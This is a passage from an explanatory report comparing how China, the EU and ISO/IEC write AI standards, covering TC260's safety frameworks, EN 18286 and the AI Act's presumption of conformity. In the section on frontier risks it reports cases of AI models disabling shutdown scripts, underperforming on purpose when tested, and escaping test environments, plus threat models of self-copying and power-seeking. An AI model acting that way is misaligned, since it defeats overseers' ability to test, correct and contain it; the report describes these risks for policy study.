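- SC42, in full SAC/TC28/SC42, is the AI subcommittee under SAC. It mirrors the ISO/IEC committee of the same number, and its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). It writes general AI standards, including those on risk management and trustworthiness.
- TC260 is the national cybersecurity committee. It works under the guidance of CAC and writes most of the standards on AI safety and security.
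- MIIT/TC1 is the industry ministry's own AI committee, set up around the end of 2024. It writes industry standards and had eight working groups by the end of 2025.

The National AI Standardization General Group, a coordinating body, helps decide who is responsible for each national standard, but it has not prevented overlap. In October 2025 SC42 produced GB/T 46347-2025, on assessing an organisation's ability to manage AI risk. Nine months later MIIT approved YD/T 7173-2026, which sets requirements for much the same ability. SC42 is building an evaluation system for embodied AI, while MIIT/TC1 has its own standard on benchmark tests for embodied AI. SC42 also handles agent identity and interconnection, while TC260 wants standards on the security of interconnection.

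SESEC sees potential for competition between SC42 and MIIT/TC1. That competition is limited because some of the same people and institutes work across committees. Wei Kai, secretary-general of MIIT/TC1, is also a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety group, and CESI, which hosts SC42, heads the list of drafters on TC260's practice guide. But this overlap does not settle which of two risk-management standards a customer or an inspector will ask a developer to meet.

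### From risk framework to standard

The TC260 committee first publishes a framework that describes risks and possible countermeasures, then a blueprint of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and finally drafts of those standards.

TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this version as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law. The blueprint for standards, the AI Safety Standards System V1.0, followed in January 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* reports that TC260 had already published 12 recommended national standards in this field and had six more under way, along with one mandatory standard.

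TC260 published Framework 2.0 in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies two main changes: a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Carnegie Endowment researchers Sheehan and Singer treat the framework as a standards roadmap and see it as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

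A new blueprint was due next, but the newsletter AI Safety in China noted that TC260 had not published one by April 2026. It did set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, in March 2026 to take over most of the work from a group that also handled quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9, and its vice-chairs include people from the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry. The newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, has since joined WG9.

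In April TC260 listed six priorities for 2026:

- Classifying and grading the security of AI applications.
- Assessing how mature an organisation's AI security capabilities are.
- Services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions.
- Agent safety.
- Guardrails, meaning controls that block unsafe inputs, outputs or actions.
- Data security and personal information.

Work on agents soon became more specific. A 90-page TC260 report, described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards, six of them planned for the next year or two. The first on the list was a foundational security framework for agents.

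The first priority produced a draft on 15 July 2026. Under the draft, an application's developer or operator identifies risks by considering the setting it is used in, the task it performs, and how capable and autonomous it is. They then judge each harm's likelihood and severity and assign one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". An appendix sorts the risks into five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. The overall level is the highest one assigned, so an application with a "general" information risk and a "major" physical risk would count as "major".

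The draft sorts applications into grades, which will not improve safety until someone attaches requirements to them. WG9 is working on guidance documents for six fields (broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services) that could supply some of these requirements. It is unclear when the grading standard will be ready. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *China* tracker both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments. The year may be a misprint, because 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication.

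Framework 3.0 was released on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drew on research institutes and companies and again worked under CAC's guidance. The new version gives agents and embodied AI their own risk categories and adds an appendix with a risk-management framework for agents. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng says the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can measure companies against it. If Wen is right, companies have reason to follow parts of the framework before standards exist for them.

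### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both protection from accidental harm, which English calls safety, and protection from deliberate harm, which English calls security. Putting a cybersecurity committee in charge of AI safety is therefore less odd in Chinese than it may seem in English. The English translation of the 2024 guidelines uses "safety", "security" or both, as the translators saw fit. For the same reason, TC260's blueprint appears in English as both the AI Safety Standards System and the AI Security Standards System.

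The word *anquan* covers national and economic security as well as safety, and this affects what the committees write. The *anquan* risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) include false outputs, biased algorithms, leaks of personal data, poisoned training data, robots that injure people and models that do not shut down when instructed. They also include foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips and software, which few English speakers would call a safety problem. TC260 has also drafted guidelines on "ethical security", according to LexisCN's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026).

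Treating accidents and attacks together has some merit, because many of the same controls would help with both. If an agent deletes a company's files, for example, the cause might be a misunderstanding or an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page.

A count of *anquan* standards is a poor measure of safety in the narrower sense, because a committee could publish a dozen on data protection, content and network security and none on whether a model does what its operators intend. The word also covers political control. In Framework 3.0, TC260 identifies the harm from an attacker bypassing a model's guardrails as the output of illegal information, which in China includes forbidden political speech.

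### Which frontier risks have reached standards

TC260's frameworks have covered loss of control from the start. In 2024 the committee wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the committee sharpened this warning in 2025 by adding a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". Framework 3.0, from 2026, describes cases that developers and testers had already reported, in which models disabled shutdown scripts, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of test environments into real outside systems. Its preface also warns of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

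Much less of this has reached a standard, as far as public documents show:

| Risk | Furthest stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its permissions or misreads its instructions | Mandatory standard in preparation; draft practice guide on how agents interact |
| An operator cannot control an AI system | General controllability requirement in YD/T 7173-2026 |
| A model deceives testers, hides its abilities or refuses to shut down | Framework 3.0; part of a state-backed benchmark |
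| An AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power | Frameworks |
| An AI accelerates its own improvement | Preface to Framework 3.0 |

Loss of control is entering China's rules mainly through provisions on AI agents. In May 2026 CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines include no test method or pass mark. TC260's agent report mostly covers more immediate problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

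Chinese experts have also led work on ISO/IEC TS 8200, an international specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It helps engineers think about how to hand control back to a person. This is more useful for a factory system that hands over control as designed than for a model that disables its shutdown script.

One likely reason for the gap is that there is no agreed way to measure these risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. A committee would find it hard to set a pass mark for deception before testers can measure it reliably.

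AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk of losing control over artificial general intelligence but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. That ranking is harder to defend now that TC260 itself lists models that have resisted shutdown. The Straits Times also reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past the controls of a British government test environment in August 2026.

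### Coordination, speed and numbers

The case for state planning is fairly strong within a single committee. TC260's draft practice guide lists as drafters two state banks, data centres or research institutes serving the health, education, transport and emergency ministries, the national cybersecurity emergency team, and companies including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi. An industry-led system would struggle to get all of them to work on one document. The planners can also order a safety standard that companies might prefer to avoid, such as a mandatory standard on agents. NIST's practices for agents, by comparison, are voluntary.

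Coordination is weaker between committees, and planning does not ensure that safety comes first. For 2026, SC42 planned three lines of work: AI in industry, compatibility between AI hardware and software, and participation in international standards. Safety appears mainly in the third, through a proposed standard on the risks of generative AI. SESEC saw the committee's priorities shifting towards applications that are profitable for industry. A state that plans standards mainly to build an industry can neglect safety much as companies do.

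The speed of China's standards work is easier to demonstrate. On 5 February 2026, a warning was published in MIIT's vulnerability database about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China. Within about two months, TC260 had drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring and removing OpenClaw safely. TC260 also turned its April draft of ethics guidelines into a finished guide in May.

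But this speed is mostly in practice guides, which the secretariat can issue itself and which are not binding. It also leaves little time for criticism. LexisCN dates the ethics draft to 17 April and the comment deadline to 26 April. Digital Policy Alert records a two-week consultation on agent interactions. Experts in SC42 wanted to publish a national standard on generative AI risks before the international specification was final, partly to gain a first-mover advantage. Haste might do little harm in a terminology standard, but a safety standard with the wrong tests can create false confidence, as the old dresser standard did.

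Part of China's standards work concerns content rules. Sheehan and Singer write of the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content, which continues alongside newer concerns about open models and loss of control. Work on content filters may carry over to other dangers, since a filter can also block instructions for making a weapon, but it carries over less well to actions. CAICT's results from early 2026, for agents that run on phones and other devices, showed low rates of harmful content, but many systems could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. One possible explanation is that developers put most effort into what regulators check. Another is that filtering text is an older and easier problem.

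The numerical targets have a similar effect on the committees. SC42 is writing a nine-part series on grading the intelligence of consumer devices, with separate parts for televisions, glasses, speakers and earphones. There may be good technical reasons for the split, but if each part counts as a standard, the series adds nine to the total. A standard on agents that resist shutdown would add one and take far longer to write.

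## Standards with legal effect: the European Union's presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards written by private bodies, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act of 2024 applies this method to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. Others are part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device.

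### From a legal requirement to a presumption

A harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has requested to support EU law, goes through eight steps:

1. Legislators write a broad requirement. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. It gives no figure for accuracy.
2. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three recognised European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The AI request went to CEN and CENELEC and covers ten subjects.
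3. Experts write a draft in JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts. Commission officials attend as observers, but they neither draft nor vote.
4. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest may comment.
5. The national members of CEN and CENELEC hold a formal vote.
6. The Commission assesses the finished standard. Its checklist includes whether the standard is consistent with EU law, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
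7. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union.
8. From then on, authorities must presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The last step shifts the burden of proof. Suppose an authority doubts that a tool for screening job applications is accurate enough. The provider, the company that puts the tool on the market under its own name, would normally have to show how it met Article 15. If the provider has followed a cited standard on accuracy, the authority instead has to show that the tool falls short.

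Under Article 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), the presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that" a standard covers the requirement in question. Each cited standard therefore has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption does not cover articles missing from the annex. If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

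Using the standard remains voluntary, but doing without it can be expensive. A provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess its own system if it has applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national authority. For small companies in particular, the standard may be the only affordable route.

### Common specifications and the Code of Practice

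If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss their deadline or deliver something inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements that it issues itself. Following them gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. Departing from them is harder than departing from a standard, because the provider must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

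The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay to the AI standards but was not planning common specifications, because the standards process reflects the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. That is a fair reason to prefer standards, but it does not help providers in the meantime, since guidance can explain a requirement but does not shift the burden of proof.

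Article 40 also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but according to the European Commission the standards now in preparation concern only high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and the Commission has endorsed a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help them comply.

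The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) describe the effect of such codes as limited. A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but doing so does not create a presumption of conformity.

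Much of the Code is also less specific than a good standard would be. Under Commitment 8, for example, a provider must allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, supporting and monitoring, and assuring the management of systemic risk. It must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and it must promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted entirely to interpreting this one commitment and includes a detailed checklist for providers. A standards committee would normally settle such details in the standard itself. The EU therefore has a legal mechanism that could give force to safety standards for frontier models, but it has no such standards.

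### EN 18286: the first standard to complete the process

The first AI standard to gain the presumption was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, which are the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. The draft entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, the standard was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The process took almost 50 weeks from enquiry to citation.

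The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has clauses on the following tasks for a provider:

- Identify the legal requirements that apply, and write a strategy for complying with them.
- Assign responsibilities, and supply competent staff and other resources.
- Define the stages of a system's life, and control its design, data, verification and validation.
- Write the product documentation.
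- Manage suppliers and changes to the system.
- Monitor the system after release, report serious incidents and deal with nonconformities.
- Review and improve the quality management system itself.

Most of these tasks come from Article 17 of the AI Act, which lists what a provider's quality management system must include. The clause on product documentation relates to Article 11, which requires providers to draw up technical documentation before they release a system. EN 18286 requires providers to have procedures for handling risk and data, but other standards cover the detailed requirements on those subjects in Articles 9 and 10.

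The legal basis for presuming conformity with Article 17 is not entirely clear. Article 40, as enacted in 2024, gives high-risk systems a presumption of conformity with the requirements in one section of the Act, Articles 8 to 15. That section includes technical documentation but not Article 17. The Commission nevertheless treats the presumption as available for Article 17 through a standard, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents EN 18286 as a clearer way to show conformity with that article.

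The Commission's checklist, evidently made for standards on product properties, is also an awkward fit for EN 18286. One criterion is that a standard should set requirements for the product and not for the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 has to set requirements for the company, and does so at some length, because Article 17 is about how the company works.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

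European bodies prefer to adopt international standards where they can, but the Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and concluded that it would not satisfy Article 17. It found that the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system.

ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which organisations usually take to mean uncertainty about their own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A bank whose model wrongly rejects a few hundred loan applicants may see little risk to its objectives, since most of them will go elsewhere, but under the AI Act the relevant risk is the harm to those applicants.

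Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare the two standards in more detail in *EN 18286*. All three work for BSI, which sells certification services, so they have an interest in persuading clients that a second standard adds something, but their comparison is specific enough to be useful. The clauses on leadership, planning and staff overlap heavily, but ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to the AI Act's requirements for a compliance strategy, reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. It also lets an organisation select which controls to apply. Following ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company governs AI responsibly as an organisation, while EN 18286 requires it to keep evidence for each AI system its quality management system covers.

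EN 18286 also defines quality differently from the ISO 9000 vocabulary, where it is the degree to which a product meets the requirements of customers and other interested parties. In EN 18286, quality means meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. This definition gives more weight to the people a system affects, such as a rejected job applicant, who is not a customer of the company that made the screening tool.

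EN 18286 is a management-system standard, so a provider could follow it carefully and still choose too low a pass mark for its screening tool. A different standard covers what counts as accurate enough, and it was still a draft when the Commission cited EN 18286.

### The standards still in draft

Naderi and colleagues list five companion drafts. All five carried the prefix "prEN", which marks a European draft, in July 2026:

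| Subject | Articles of the AI Act | Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17, and 11 on documentation | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
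| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |

*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October. Its headline calls EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. At that point the presumption covered how providers organise their work, but not yet the properties of the systems themselves, which matter most for safety. The draft standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are the most likely to include test methods, and perhaps pass marks.

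The order is unsurprising because JTC 21 could adapt the general structure of existing quality standards. The draft of EN 18286 has annexes that match its clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. No comparable model exists for a robustness standard that has to work for a medical scanner, an exam-marking tool and a power grid control system.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission made its first request in 2023 so that the committee could start work before the AI Act was final. CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver in 2025 but missed that date. In 2025 the Commission also replaced the 2023 request with an amended one to match the Act as adopted.

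In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its research centre reviewed every draft. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards related to one another, and what each should cover. JTC 21 had not settled these basic design questions in the year the standards were due.

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with a package of measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the package as exceptional. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that normally write the text would receive these drafts for information and final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft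 was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote.

Both changes are open to objection. A small group can write faster than a large one, but its members are likely to be experts whose employers pay for their time, so the change could increase the influence of large companies. Skipping the vote removes the last opportunity to correct a draft. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, so a robustness test could be published even after a commenter had found a serious flaw in it. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but that would add to the delay the measures were supposed to reduce.

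CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that they consulted the organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. This answers only part of the objection, because commenters still have less assurance that anyone will act on their comments before the standard takes effect. EN 18286, at least, did go to a formal vote.

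### The Digital Omnibus: new dates for high-risk duties

The delay became a legal problem because high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. Providers would have had to meet broad requirements before any standard defined what was enough to comply. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities and assessors that the Act requires.

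The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules would apply only once the necessary standards and other support tools were in place (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The proposal also set latest dates, after which the rules would apply even if the standards and tools were not ready.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the link and kept fixed dates:

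- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products, 12 months later than planned.

The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original duties would have started.

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council tell the Commission to have standards, guidance and other support ready in time, to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. A floating date would have reduced certainty, because providers could not have planned for a date that depended on a future Commission decision. It would also have given some companies an incentive to delay the standards, since those that wanted the rules to start later had employees on the committee whose progress decided the date. A fixed date removes that incentive, because a company that slows the standards down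 now risks facing the duties without them.

Because the dates are fixed, the duties may again take effect before the standards are ready. If a draft moved at the pace of EN 18286, it would need to enter enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, and providers would have no time to apply it before the deadline. Skipping the formal vote would save some weeks. If the remaining standards are still late, the Commission will have to choose between guidance, common specifications and another postponement.

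A postponement also has effects after it ends. A provider that has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without ever meeting a standard on accuracy. AI developers update their products often, and a significant design change would make the full requirements apply, but the rule still gives providers some reason to avoid improving old systems.

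The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery to separate sectoral rules and simplifies some entries in the EU's database of AI systems. It creates more work for the standards bodies, because the legislators want the Commission to request additional standards for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and a product law. These standards are supposed to build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, most of which are not finished.

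### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The AI Act gives standards committees some questions that engineering cannot settle, unlike the strength of a lift cable, which committees of engineers have long decided with few objections. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, including risks to fundamental rights such as the right to non-discrimination.

A tool for checking welfare claims might wrongly flag 3 per cent of honest claimants from one ethnic group and 1 per cent of other honest claimants. A statistician can measure this gap, but deciding whether it is acceptable requires a judgement about fairness. If a standard sets a maximum gap, a private committee has made that judgement for the whole EU. If the standard only requires the provider to choose and document a limit, the provider makes the judgement and may still benefit from the presumption of conformity.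 The enquiry draft of EN 18286 puts its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in an informative annex, which offers guidance but adds no requirements.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, took this problem to the Ombudsman in 2025. It argued that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies" and that the Commission had failed to apply principles of transparency, openness and accountability to it. The group wanted:

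- The Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts.
- Consultants to declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- Minutes and working documents to be public.
- A better balance between industry and the rest of society.

The claim about dominance is hard to check because JTC 21's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, not the expert's professional affiliation. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics, but pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

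This figure is weaker evidence of balance than it appears. "Independents" may include consultants with industry clients, and the complainants wanted consultants to disclose those ties. A headcount also does not measure influence, since an expert whose employer pays for two days of drafting a week will shape a text more than a volunteer who attends a monthly call.

The senior positions offer better evidence of some balance. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays for some of this participation through annual grants averaging 1.37 million euros to ANEC and 366,000 euros to ETUC, which must cover all their standards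 work, from toys and household appliances to AI. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

### The court rulings and the Commission's reply

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the complaint. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In March 2024, it ruled in favour of Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, which had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people should have free access to the law. Standards bodies sell their documents, so the ruling threatened part of their income as well as their control over access.

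The Commission accepted both judgments in its reply but interpreted them narrowly. It agreed that it must monitor the process and check the results, and reported that seven of its officials were following JTC 21. But it maintained that the standards bodies, which are private organisations, are responsible for the technical content. A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. The 2024 ruling therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and the Commission argued that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

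This is a plausible reading of the ruling, but it leaves the complainants' main concern unanswered. By the time the Commission cites a standard, the committee has already decided which risks to tolerate. On the Commission's reasoning, the public now has a right to see EN 18286, which is mostly about procedures, but not the working papers on risk management, where choices about acceptable harm are more likely to arise. The public enquiry lets outsiders comment on a draft, but not see who argued for a particular clause or why.

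The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their technical knowledge. Although this is a good argument against banning conflicted experts, it is a poor one against disclosure, because an engineer from a large AI company could contribute just as much to the committee if the public knew who the employer was. On disclosure, the Commission replied only that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

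A private committee would still be undemocratic if it were more transparent. Legislators, or the Commission through common specifications, could instead decide questions such as the largest acceptable gap between ethnic groups. Both are more accountable to the public than JTC 21, though they would still need its experts to explain what is technically possible. The committee could keep the more technical questions, such as how to measure the gap with a small sample.

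The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, sided with the complainants at least on openness. She asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, in a request announced on 27 November (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman's findings are not binding, but the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026), so Parliament and the Council could write disclosure rules into the law.

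## National, sector and international standards: how the levels fit together

EN 18286 covers much of the same material as ISO/IEC 42001, which already existed when the European committee started work. Overlaps like this are common because committees write AI standards at three levels, and no authority divides the work between them.

| Level | Who writes the standard | Who must accept it | What it can best specify |
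|---|---|---|---|
| International | Committees of ISO, IEC and ITU | Nobody, until a government, regulator or customer adopts it | Terms, measurement methods, management processes |
| National or regional | Bodies such as TC260, BSI or CEN-CENELEC | Sellers in that market, if a law or contract demands it | Details of local law; how much risk a society tolerates |
| Sector | Committees for one industry, such as carmaking | That industry's regulators and buyers | Specific hazards, test conditions and pass marks |

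Sector standards can be international, like the main safety standard for car electronics, or national, like China's YD/T series for communications.

### How standards move between levels

The simplest route is identical adoption, in which a national body republishes an international text under its own number. Standards bodies in all three of the largest markets have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023) this way. ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024)* (2024) is an identical American edition. *GB/T 45081-2024* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the Chinese edition, makes only minimal editorial changes, such as shortening the title. CEN approved the international text without modification in March 2026. Standards bodies in 34 countries then had until September to publish it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The UK was included because BSI remained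 a member of CEN after Brexit.

Adopting a standard does not give it legal effect. A company can follow the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 and still gain no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission found the text unsuitable for the Act's article on quality management.

Committees also borrow from international standards without adopting them. According to SESEC, the Chinese standard GB/T 46347 draws on ISO/IEC 23894 for the steps of risk management but adds its own risk levels and a way to calculate them. A developer that follows ISO/IEC 23894 therefore cannot assume that it meets GB/T 46347.

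Two agreements are meant to prevent such differences between Europe and the rest of the world. The Vienna Agreement links CEN with ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement links CENELEC with IEC. Under both, one side can lead the drafting while members of both sides comment and vote in parallel. In 2022, the international AI committee set up a group to look for European projects that the two sides could develop jointly (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Joint work is limited, however, because the European committee has to write requirements that match the AI Act, and delegates from countries without such a law have little reason to spend years on them.

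### The trade rule and its exceptions

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires governments to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, "as a basis" for their technical regulations where those standards exist or are nearly finished. The agreement has similar rules for conformity assessment procedures and for the bodies that write voluntary standards.

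The agreement lets a government depart from an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. In 2002 Peru won a case against the European Communities, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species although an international food standard allowed others. The EU would have a better defence for EN 18286, because it wants to protect people's health and rights, whereas 42001 lets an organisation define risk in terms of its own objectives.

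The rule has limited force for AI. It covers goods but not services, so it applies to a scanner that contains AI but probably not to an online chatbot. It also has no effect where no international standard exists, as with most of the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Enforcement is uncertain because the WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the result by appealing.

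### SC 42 and the 42000 series

ISO and IEC created the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), in 2017 under JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology. SC 42 writes general AI standards and advises other committees that want to cover AI in their own fields. ISO lists dozens of committees that can read SC 42's documents, including those for medical equipment, road vehicles, machinery and lifts.

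Four of its documents come up most often in discussions of AI governance:

- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess risks, choose controls, assess the impact of AI systems on people and keep records. Auditors inside the organisation then check the work, and managers correct what has gone wrong.
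- ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks. It adapts ISO's general risk guidelines to AI and contains no requirements against which anyone could certify a company.
- ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessment. It helps an organisation work out whom a system might affect, how people might misuse it, and what benefits and harms could follow.
- ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001. As ISO (2025) explains, it adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for certifiers, since auditors need specialised knowledge to judge matters such as data quality.

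None of the four involves testing how a model behaves. ISO (2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The standard also leaves organisations to combine it with other frameworks and their own experience. Two certified companies could therefore differ widely in how, and how much, they test similar chatbots. ISO/IEC 42006 should make their auditors more competent, but the auditors will still assess the management system.

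Other SC 42 documents come closer to testing. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure how well a model sorts items into classes. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to assess a neural network's robustness using formal methods, meaning mathematical proof. For instance, an engineer might prove that changing the brightness of any pixel by less than 1 per cent would not make a network misclassify a particular picture of a stop sign. Neither document sets a pass mark, and both suit models with a narrow task better than general-purpose chatbots. SC 42 and the software-testing committee have a joint group working on a broader series, ISO/IEC 42119, with a planned part on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

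### Why sectors write their own standards

Industries with dangerous machines had safety standards long before SC 42 existed. Many of these standards concern functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as one that stops a press when a hand crosses a light beam.

The general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, grades safety functions on four levels. At level 3, a function in continuous use should fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. Testing alone can hardly show this, because engineers would need about 30 million hours of operation without such a failure, or 3,400 years for a single machine, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was low enough. For software, the standard therefore relies on disciplined development, with written specifications, design reviews and thorough tests of the code. These methods work poorly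 for a neural network, because nobody writes down the rules it follows and a reviewer cannot read them off its numerical weights.

SC 42's first answer was ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists the three uses of AI that the report covers:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera system that detects a person near a saw.
- A conventional safety function that guards equipment controlled by AI, such as a mechanical stop on a robot arm that a neural network steers.
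- AI that helps engineers design a safety function, for example by generating code.

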